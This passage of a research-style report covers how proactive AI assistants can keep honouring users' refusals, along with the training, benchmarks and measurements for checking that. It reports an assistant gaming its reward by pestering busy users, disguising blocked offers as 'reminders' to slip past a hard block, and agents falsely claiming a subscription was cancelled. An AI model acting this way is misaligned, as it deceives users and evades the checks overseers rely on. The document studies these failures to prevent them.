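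Participants accepted 68% of offers under this rule, compared with 39% when the researchers reversed every change, so that declining help made the next offer more likely, and 44% when the changes were random. They also answered 62% of questions correctly under this rule, compared with 51% with reversed changes and 55% with random ones.

The reversed version shows that an assistant can do worse by learning the wrong lesson from people's responses, though the experiment can't isolate the effect of refusals because all six changes were reversed together. With the proper rule, the software made about 14 offers in 20 questions, slightly more than the other two versions, but the difference was small enough to be chance. One wrong answer without help was enough to cancel any refusal, because it lowered the threshold by as much as the strongest refusal had raised it. That may suit a quiz, but Ruth's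 refusal should not lapse because she later makes a mistake in her calendar.

### What an assistant may learn instead

An assistant trained to avoid refusals might learn to make offers when the user is too busy to refuse them. Suppose an accepted offer scores 1, a dismissed offer scores −1 and an ignored offer scores 0. When Ruth is free, she accepts 30% of offers and dismisses 50%, so an offer scores −0.2 on average. While she is giving a presentation, she accepts 5%, dismisses 3% and ignores the rest, so an offer scores 0.02 on average. Training would therefore favour making offers during the presentation. Penalising the assistant for every message it sends, and more heavily at busy moments, would remove that advantage.

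Letting an assistant make several suggestions at once can also hide refusals in the results. Lu and colleagues let GPT-4o make up to three suggestions and counted the set as accepted if the reward model accepted any of them. GPT-4o's rate of unnecessary offers fell from 52% to 36%. Some of the extra suggestions may have been useful, but a real person would have had to read them all.

An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by hardly ever offering anything. When the same researchers showed GPT-4o the reward model's assessment of a draft offer and let it reconsider, unnecessary offers fell only to 45%, while the share of needs it caught dropped from 98% to 57%. Models tended to respond to the feedback by saying nothing.

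An assistant that learns from refusals to stay silent may keep staying silent, because it then gets no responses to learn from. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an assistant that watches how someone uses their computer and receives 1 for each offer they accept and 0 for each one they reject. To keep Coco from drifting into silence, its designers also look at what the person does after it stays quiet, and count the silence as a mistake if the person seems to have needed help.

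That is sensible for someone who has refused nothing. But suppose Ruth tells her assistant to stop suggesting changes to her meetings, then moves one herself. Coco's method could treat this as a missed opportunity and punish the assistant for obeying her. *Deep Personalization* acknowledges that such moments are possible chances to help, not confirmed wishes. A developer should leave out any moment that a refusal covers.

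Another approach is to train an assistant to predict what silence would achieve. In *See, Foresee, Act*, Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) built a shop assistant that watches short video clips of customers and chooses between five actions, including holding back. It first predicts the result of each action, for example that holding back might let a customer keep comparing two products undisturbed. It chose the preferred action in 64% of 509 test cases. This fell to 48% when the researchers removed only the prediction about holding back, even though the assistant could still choose to hold back. However, GPT-4o scored 69% on the same test, most of the training examples were artificial, and every case ended before the customer could turn the assistant away.

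Simulated users may also be far too patient. Those in *ProPerSim* rate every recommendation immediately and honestly, even when 24 arrive in an hour, and they never delete the app. Kim and colleagues leave delayed and unreliable feedback to future work. The simulated users in *Towards Proactive Information Probing* are less patient and may refuse to answer, or become less satisfied if the chatbot repeats its questions, changes the subject or interrupts. But each conversation has at most eight turns, too few to simulate someone who has dismissed the same offer every day for a month.

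A better simulator would model users who sometimes ignore messages, refuse indirectly, or leave for good. These users would also occasionally accept an offer out of weariness. The reward should not count that as a success, because the assistant could otherwise learn that nagging works.

### Written rules

Companies also write documents describing how their models should behave and use them in training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, even when it has concerns, and should not manipulate them. The constitution also gives high priority to not undermining legitimate efforts to stop or correct an AI. Claude may object to being stopped or corrected, but it may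 not resist through deception or sabotage.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the assistant from treating OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself. It is more concrete than the constitution about agents that work alone. An agent must keep to an agreed scope, which covers what it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The scope must also include a time at which the agent stops unless someone renews its permission, so if Ruth forgets about a task, the agent will eventually stop without her having to tell it to.

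The constitution mostly explains reasons and relies on judgement, which should help with unforeseen cases, such as a hint that someone wants to end a chat. The Model Spec's time limit is easier to check. Neither document settles whether "No thanks" to Friday also covers Monday, or how long the refusal lasts.

Both documents generally give more weight to the business that deploys the model than to the person using it, while protecting users' basic interests. If a shop instructs its assistant to recommend products and a customer tells it to stop, the better reading of both documents seems to be that it should stop. But a developer shouldn't leave the model to work that out. Rules for a model also don't control the rest of a product, so a company can train its model to say goodbye politely and still have other software send a notification an hour later.

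### Whether the training carries over

No company can train an assistant on every refusal it will encounter. An assistant trained only on declined meetings might still pester Ruth about train tickets, or miss a refusal that she phrases as an excuse.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that some training carries over to very different situations. After the researchers taught older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, misbehaviour fell to almost nothing on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. When the researchers instead trained on cases resembling the test, the models did better on it but no better in separate audits.

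This suggests that an assistant should be taught why it should respect a refusal, as well as shown many examples of people saying no. It might practise advising a user whose colleague keeps repeating an invitation the user has declined. But the experiments concerned unethical behaviour, and an assistant that would never blackmail anyone could still repeat an offer to move a meeting after the user has declined it. Such persistence looks like helpfulness, which the rest of its training rewards.

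The agent that Sun and colleagues trained improved at following eight user preferences that were left out of its training. When trained without a reward for following preferences, the agent improved at first and then got worse. Its compliance with one preference, for replies in a particular data format, fell from almost perfect to about 30%. All of these preferences concerned how the agent should communicate during one task, so the result provides little evidence about whether an agent would still honour a refusal three months later.

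### Trained restraint and hard settings

A hard setting uses ordinary code to block the offers Ruth has refused, so it doesn't depend on generalisation. It works the first time, and Ruth can inspect it. It also stays in place when the company replaces the model, even though the new model may behave differently.

Ordinary code can't recognise an indirect refusal, so a trained model has to. Training also has to prevent behaviour that no setting can block, such as a guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye or a question that brings the refused subject up again.

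Training and a hard setting work best together. If a trained assistant still tried to send Ruth 80 refused offers a year, a hard setting that caught 95% of them would let four through. The number could be higher, because offers that the model fails to recognise as refused may also be difficult for the software to classify.

Developers have to be careful when training a model with the block in place. If blocked offers aren't penalised, training doesn't discourage the model from making them. If each one is penalised, the model may learn to disguise them, for example by calling a suggestion to move a meeting a "reminder". If an offer gets past the block and Ruth accepts it, the model would even earn a reward. The adapted formula removes that reward, but only if whoever scores the training recognises the disguised offer. Developers should therefore have people read a sample of the messages that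 got through and score them by what Ruth is being asked to do, whatever label the software gave them.

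## Measuring respect for refusals over long use

Even after training an assistant to respect refusals and adding a hard setting, a developer may not know whether it will still respect Ruth's "no" three months later. The simplest test checks only the assistant's reply after a simulated user declines an offer. An assistant can pass by writing "OK, I've left it on Thursday" and still make the same offer the following week.

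### What a single conversation can't show

A refusal can lose its effect while the assistant still has a record of it. *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long tasks, calls this "behavioral state decay", in which information that should shape an agent's actions stops influencing its next decision. The paper covers information such as task requirements and failed attempts, but a refusal also has to influence decisions made long afterwards.

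How a product stores a refusal affects when that refusal is likely to fail. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares several assistants and companions. In one assistant, Leon, a model judges whether the user's reply is a refusal, and a refusal then becomes a lasting rule. The main risk is therefore at the start, when the model might misread a reply such as "maybe later". Another assistant, GAIA, relies on a prompt instruction not to repeat declined offers, so a refusal lasts only as long as the model follows that instruction. A short test could catch Leon misreading a reply, but it would probably miss GAIA repeating a declined offer after longer use.

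An assistant can also repeat a refused offer in different words. After Ruth refuses to move her budget meeting, the assistant might write, "Thursday looks crowded. Shall I sort it out?" A test that searches for the words "move" and "meeting" would miss this.

A third problem is that annoyed users leave. Suppose 100 people each get one offer a day. Sixty dismiss 40% of their offers and the other 40 dismiss 90%, so the overall dismissal rate is 60%. If 30 of those 40 stop using the assistant, the rate among the remaining users falls to 47%, although the assistant has not improved. The JetBrains study may have had this problem.

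Even a low error rate matters over months of use. If an assistant breaks a refusal on 1% of the occasions when it could, the probability of at least one lapse in 200 occasions is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An assistant that looks for clashes in Ruth's calendar four times a day would reach 200 occasions in 50 days.

Short tests often miss rare lapses. An assistant that lapses in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a lapse. Even one that lapses in 3% of trials would do so about one time in 20, so a clean result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 300 trials without a lapse.

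These figures assume that every occasion carries the same independent risk, but lapses may cluster. If the software failed to save Ruth's refusal, she could get the same offer every day while most other users get none. A developer should therefore report how many users had any lapse and how many lapses the worst-affected users had, as well as the average.

### Five things to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
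|---|---|
| Time from refusal to quiet | The time between the refusal arriving and the last message or action that it covers |
| Repeated offers | Offers that the refusal covers, as a share of the chances to make one |
| Wrongly withheld offers | Offers outside the refusal that the assistant stops making because of it, as a share of those it would otherwise have made |
| Arguments | The share of refusals after which the assistant tries to change the person's mind, asks for a reason or appeals to feelings |
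| Switching off | The share of all the people who started who turn off the offers or the whole assistant |

Time to quiet should cover only work that was already under way or queued. If the assistant goes quiet in two seconds and makes a new offer three weeks later, the time to quiet is still two seconds, and the new offer counts as a repeated offer. The developer should report the longest times as well as the median. If an assistant stops within a second in 99 cases and takes three days in the hundredth, the median is at most one second, even though one user waited three days for it to stop.

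The tester has to count both the repeated offers and the occasions when the assistant would normally have made the offer. If the assistant makes no offers about meetings for a month, it may be respecting Ruth's refusal, or her calendar may have had no clashes. Reworded offers, such as "Shall I sort it out?", also count as repeats.

An assistant that never sends anything would score perfectly on measures of repeated offers and arguments, so the evaluation also counts offers it wrongly withholds. For example, if Ruth refuses suggestions about meetings and the assistant also stops warning her about late trains, it has read her refusal too broadly.

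Switching off is harder to interpret. Someone who turns off unprompted offers but keeps asking the assistant for help may be happy because the setting worked, while someone who deletes the app after refusing the same offer five times is not happy. A study should record these cases separately. It should also count people who stop using the assistant without changing any settings, because many won't bother to look for the switch.

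### An illustrative 30-day test

The following test is a hypothetical example. A language model plays Ruth in ordinary conversation, but a script fixes her refusals, dismissals and silences. The software runs for 30 simulated days with a working calendar and inbox and a set of colleagues.

| Day | What happens | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ruth uses the assistant normally | How often it makes each kind of offer |
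| 4 | She answers "No thanks" to moving the budget meeting | It doesn't suggest another day or ask again by email |
| 6, 7 and 9 | She dismisses offers to book lunch | The offers become rarer, then stop arriving as messages |
| 11 | She writes, "I'm sick of you rearranging my diary" | It stops suggesting changes to any meeting but still warns her about late trains |
| 14 | She doesn't answer a request to email a colleague | It neither sends the email nor contacts the colleague another way |
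| 17 | A long chat triggers compaction, and the developer installs a new model | The refusal from day 11 still holds |
| 21 | She writes "Stop messaging me" while three offers are waiting in a queue | None of the three arrives |
| 22 | She asks about the weather | It answers without adding an offer |
| 25 | A sensor reports a gas leak | It warns her about the leak and mentions nothing else |
| 28 | She writes, "You can message me again" | Messages resume, but suggestions about meetings don't |

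The tester also runs the same month without the refusals, dismissals and silences. Suppose the assistant makes ten suggestions about meetings and sends ten train warnings between days 12 and 20 in this second version. In the version with refusals, it makes one suggestion and sends six warnings. It has therefore repeated an offer on one of ten occasions and wrongly withheld four of ten warnings. Without the second version, the tester couldn't tell whether the refusal caused the missing warnings.

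One run is far too short to find rare lapses. Thirty runs with ten chances to lapse in each would give 300, but the wording and order of events should vary between runs. Otherwise the model might respond to the same script in the same way every time, and the developer would learn little more than from a single run.

The script should also include refusals that Ruth only implies. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), agents tried to cancel a user's subscription while the company's website offered discounts or a pause. The agents accepted none of these offers in 1,343 attempts when the user had ruled them out beforehand, but accepted a discount or pause in 168 of 1,343 when the user had only asked to cancel. Almost all of these cases came from three of the 17 models, so a tester who tried a different model might have missed the problem.

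Results from the same benchmark give a good reason to score an assistant by the software's records rather than by what it tells the user. In 184 of the 440 attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that the subscription had been cancelled.

### Benchmarks in which nobody says no

Most benchmarks for proactive assistants test when to help, and few include a user who can refuse. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced PITCH, which tests when an agent should speak in a group chat. Eighty-nine people held 35 conversations about research or plans such as a trip. Afterwards they wrote 384 messages that an AI could usefully have contributed. For each message, members of the group marked the best moment for it and an acceptable range, or said it should not appear.

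When 15 models had to time messages as the conversation unfolded, they placed only 19% at a moment someone considered ideal and 46% before anyone would have accepted them. When they could read the whole conversation first, they placed 58% at an ideal moment and 93% within someone's acceptable range. Outside volunteers who also had to decide live did slightly better than the models, placing 24% at an ideal moment and 40% too early.

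The models' reasoning suggests why they spoke so soon. In 93% of cases where a model decided to speak, its only justification was that the message was relevant at that point. It considered waiting in 0.14%. The teachers that Teo and colleagues tested in INT-Bench were similarly quick to speak.

Only 44 of PITCH's 1,091 human judgments were that a message should not appear at all. That low share is unsurprising, because participants had written the messages to be useful. Unlike Ruth's "No thanks", these judgments came afterwards and concerned messages that nobody had sent. Wang and colleagues point out that their data covers one message at a time, so it can't show how earlier interruptions affect what people want later.

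*FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of people guiding others through physical tasks such as making coffee. The guides stayed silent after 70% of completed steps in one set of recordings, where learners had seen the recipe beforehand, and after 22% in another, where learners depended on the guide. A rule that offered the next instruction after every step would suit the second group much better than the first.

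FLUID, released in November 2026, gives each piece of help its own time window. For unprompted help, the window opens at the first sign that the person may need it and closes when it would no longer be useful. The score is highest when there is enough evidence that help is needed. Suppose the first sign of a mistake appears at 0 seconds, the mistake becomes clear at 4 seconds, and a warning is useless after 12. If the assistant speaks after the mistake is clear, at time t, its score is

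√cos(π(t − 4) / 16)

A warning at 4 seconds scores 1 and one at 8 seconds scores 0.84. A separate formula for early warnings gives a score of 0.3 at 0 seconds. Three researchers rated 79 remarks, each at six possible moments, and their ratings helped set the shape of the scoring curve.

FLUID does not penalise an assistant for staying silent when help was optional, and it lowers a separate precision score for unnecessary speech. But none of its scores depends on whether a user has declined help. A refusal would also need a different scoring curve, because another offer does not become more acceptable as time passes after a user says "stop".

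### Benchmarks in which the user can object

*VibeSearchBench* (May 2026) counts dismissive messages from simulated users across 200 tasks. In each task, the user begins with a vague search request and reveals more as the conversation continues. Across seven models, dismissive messages made up 0.6% to 1.8% of the user's messages on professional tasks and 2.1% to 7.9% on everyday ones.

These figures aren't refusal rates, because the simulated user can't turn away an assistant that keeps asking bad questions. The simulator's instructions tell it to answer irrelevant questions with phrases such as "I don't really care about that", but not to go silent, give up, change the subject or say goodbye.

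Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, built simulated phones on which one language model plays the user and another watches and proposes tasks. In their benchmark, PARE-Bench, the user can accept a proposal, reject it, or ignore it and carry on using the phone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made proposals in 12.8% of turns, and the user eventually accepted 78% of them. GPT-5 made proposals in 28.1% of turns, and the user eventually accepted 70%.

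With Claude as the assistant, the simulated user rejected 8% of proposals immediately and set aside another 18% without answering while it looked for more information, often because it had seen only the start of an email. It later accepted 30% of the proposals it had set aside and rejected 5%, and the simulation ended before it decided on the rest. In this setting, silence usually meant "not yet" in the cases where the user eventually answered.

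PARE-Bench is a poor test of whether assistants keep respecting refusals over long use. Each scenario has at most ten turns, and the main scores don't measure whether an assistant repeats a rejected proposal. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not reproduce fatigue, emotional states or multitasking, and don't differ in personality or trust.

Knowing why someone rejected an offer is also more useful than knowing only that they did. *HALO* (2026) examined 991 rejected interventions whose timing was appropriate. Of the rejected reminders, 53% gave too little help, while 76% of the rejected actions the agent took by itself went too far. A developer who responded to both problems by having the assistant make fewer offers would miss the chance to make its reminders more useful.

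### Four simulated months

MemPABench, released in October 2026, is the closest existing test of whether an assistant keeps honouring an objection. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) based four simulated users on television characters, changing their names and other identifying details. Each user has 99 work and personal sessions with an assistant over four simulated months. The users have preferences about 14 aspects of the assistant's behaviour, including how often it may contact them unprompted. They object when it gets something wrong, and may object more urgently the third time, but the rules stop them from naming the exact setting they want.

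The researchers then gave the assistant new tasks and checked which settings it chose. It had access to its memory but not to the old conversations. Models without any memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random guessing. Three memory systems that search for relevant notes did no better. A fourth, which keeps a summary in a file and shows the model the whole file, reached 59.2%. When the researchers told the models the correct setting, they chose it about 99% of the time.

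One case closely resembles Ruth's. A user had objected at work to an unprompted reminder from the assistant, and all four memory systems had stored the objection. When the assistant later had to decide how freely to contact the user, only the file-based system retrieved the objection, and the assistant chose correctly only with that system. The others retrieved past events, including, in one case, the unwanted reminder.

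The file-based system also had the opposite problem, often applying a preference from work to personal life or the reverse. It chose correctly in both settings for only 14% of the preferences that differed between them, compared with 22% for models with no memory. An assistant like this might remember that Ruth wants no suggestions at work and stop making them at home too.

Assistants did not always behave correctly after choosing the right setting. For the five hardest settings, the assistant behaved acceptably in only 60% of the cases where it had been told the setting and had chosen it. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. After a refusal, the same habit could lead an assistant to argue with the user's decision.

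MemPABench's overall accuracy covers many preferences unrelated to refusals, such as tone and length, so it doesn't show how often an assistant fails to honour a refusal. None of the benchmark's five scores measures how many users give up on the assistant. The benchmark does show why a developer should test storage, retrieval and behaviour separately, since an assistant can fail at any of the three.

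### Randomising each prompt

Simulated users can't establish how an offer affects real people. Researchers in mobile health often study such effects with a micro-randomised trial, in which they repeatedly decide at random whether to send the same person a prompt, rather than assigning each person to one group for the whole study as in an ordinary trial. They can then compare what people do shortly after a prompt with what they do when none arrives.

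Suppose an assistant finds clashes in 100 people's calendars and offers help with a randomly chosen half of the clashes. In the first week, people resolve 70% of the clashes within a day if they get an offer and 50% if they don't, so the offer adds 20 percentage points. By the eighth week, the figures are 58% and 50%, so the offer adds only 8 points. Acceptance rates alone wouldn't show this drop, because some people who accept an offer would have fixed the clash themselves.

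*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a trial of prompts about brushing teeth. An electric toothbrush recorded when people brushed. Twice a day for 70 days, the software randomly determined whether to send a prompt. The analysis covered 69 of the 79 people enrolled. The software sent a prompt in 34% of their 9,660 half-day periods, at the time the person had said they usually brushed.

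Those times were a poor guide. In 47.6% of the 1,808 periods in which a person both received a prompt and brushed, they had brushed before the prompt arrived. When the prompt came first, people brushed an average of 2.2 hours later. The proportion of late prompts varied widely between people, so the same fixed schedule suited some much better than others.

By the study's totals, people brushed in about 54% of the periods with a prompt and 57% of those without. This doesn't prove that the prompts failed, because the share of periods with a prompt differed between participants and the comparison doesn't account for how likely each prompt was. The comparison does show why timing has to be checked before concluding that a prompt's content is useless.

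Gullapalli and colleagues developed a method that updates each person's expected brushing time as they brush. It placed prompts shortly before brushing more often than the fixed times did, and they are now using it in another trial. Ruth's assistant could similarly update its guess about when she is free. But if she has barred messages before noon, it should not write to her at ten just because she usually reads email then.

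A researcher can't randomly repeat offers that a user has refused, because the repeated offers would violate the refusal. The researcher can, however, randomise the delay after a dismissal. After a user first dismisses an offer, the software could randomly wait a day or a week before offering again, and the researcher could compare how often people accept, dismiss or explicitly refuse the next offer.

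Annoyance may also build up too slowly to show after any single prompt. If ten harmless offers together lead someone to delete the app, comparing one offer with none will miss the cause. A researcher can detect this by also assigning some people to receive fewer offers for the whole study, then comparing how many in each group leave.

### What counts as a good result

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants, argues that the lack of a clear outcome to measure is holding the field back. Mobile health researchers can learn when to intervene by testing prompts against a validated outcome that follows soon afterwards, such as tooth-brushing. An assistant that may help with anything has no equivalent, so developers who use reinforcement learning have no shared, validated reward to train towards.

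An also describes two groups of researchers who rarely cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, people working on interruptibility carefully modelled the disruption interruptions cause, but their software could do little once it interrupted. Since 2024, developers have had capable agents but have accounted for that disruption only in fragments, such as a penalty for false alarms. An proposes a benchmark that explicitly includes it, and used 131.5 hours of labelled data to check that the scores could distinguish between policies. This is a useful first step, though real users might still disagree with the scores.

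An's objection applies fully to judging whether an offer helped, but less to judging whether it broke a refusal. If Ruth has said "Stop suggesting changes to my meetings" and the assistant suggests one, a tester can count the lapse without knowing whether the change would have been good for her. Someone still has to judge what a vague refusal covers, but developers can start measuring lapses for clear refusals now.

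### Five weeks with an AI teammate

Satisfaction ratings can be a misleading substitute for a better outcome. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams who worked with an AI teammate, Alex Ivy, in weekly sessions. Alex decided when to join the chat. In nine teams, it challenged ideas when people agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions.

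The study ran for five weeks, and the main analysis used four sessions because a technical fault had affected another. Students rated the supportive version as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But teams with the supportive version rated their teamwork lower than the other teams did at the start and higher by the end, a reversal that the first session alone would not have shown.

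It isn't clear that Alex caused the improvement. The teams that found it least helpful improved the most, and Nixon and colleagues suggest that some may have bonded over putting up with it. With only 17 teams, they couldn't separate this from the effect of Alex's role.

Students also rated Alex more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the study did not predict their ratings. If Ruth's colleagues respond similarly, an assistant trained to earn high ratings could learn to talk more, even to people who want it to be quiet.

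Nixon and colleagues did not measure refusals, but a similar study could let students silence the teammate and record whether it stayed silent the following week. The interviews about Team Agent suggest that researchers should also ask students about private workarounds, since some people avoided that assistant without telling it to stop.

### Simulators, field studies and logs

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
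|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Whether a refusal survives months of planned events, including rare ones | Weariness, unusual ways of refusing, and people giving up |
| Field studies | How real people respond and, if the study randomises offers, what the offers cause | Rare lapses and slow changes, because most studies are small and short |
| Logs of ordinary use | Rare lapses among many people over a long period | Causes, refusals that the software didn't recognise, and people who have left |

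A simulator is the best place to start because a failed test doesn't disturb a real user. A developer can trigger context compaction, replace the model and simulate a gas leak in one afternoon. But simulated users, like those that developers use for training, may be more patient than real ones. A good result therefore shows that the software can honour a refusal, but not that real users will be satisfied with how it does so.

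Real activity also comes in bursts that artificial data lacks, according to *ProAgentBench* (2026), which draws on more than 500 hours of people's computer sessions. A simulator that spaces offers evenly through the day would never test what happens when six arrive in a busy fifteen minutes.

Logs can cover far more people than a field study, but they are easy to misread. In sessions that users had rated, *MemUse* (2026) examined 64 occasions when a companion app brought up something from an earlier conversation without a cue. The correlation between the accuracy of the app's memory and user satisfaction was −0.05, compared with 0.29 when users had prompted the memory themselves. This could mean that unprompted memories need better timing, but people who prompt a memory may also differ from those who don't.

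Logs are particularly unreliable when the same model both recognises refusals and counts lapses. Suppose people refuse offers 1,250 times and the model recognises 1,000 of these refusals. If the assistant obeys all 1,000, the log records no lapses, although the assistant may have ignored the other 250. People therefore need to read a random sample of conversations, including some in which the model found no refusal.

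The firmest refusals may leave no data from the user, because someone who tells the assistant to stop watching also stops supplying the information that would show whether it obeyed. The developer can still count the messages the assistant sends that person and check access records to see whether it opened their calendar.

*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) calls for long-term studies because some effects of these agents may appear only over time. Such studies should keep following people after they switch the assistant off. A short questionnaire, sent only to those who agreed to it when they joined, could ask whether they stopped using the assistant because they no longer needed help or because it kept pressing them after they refused.
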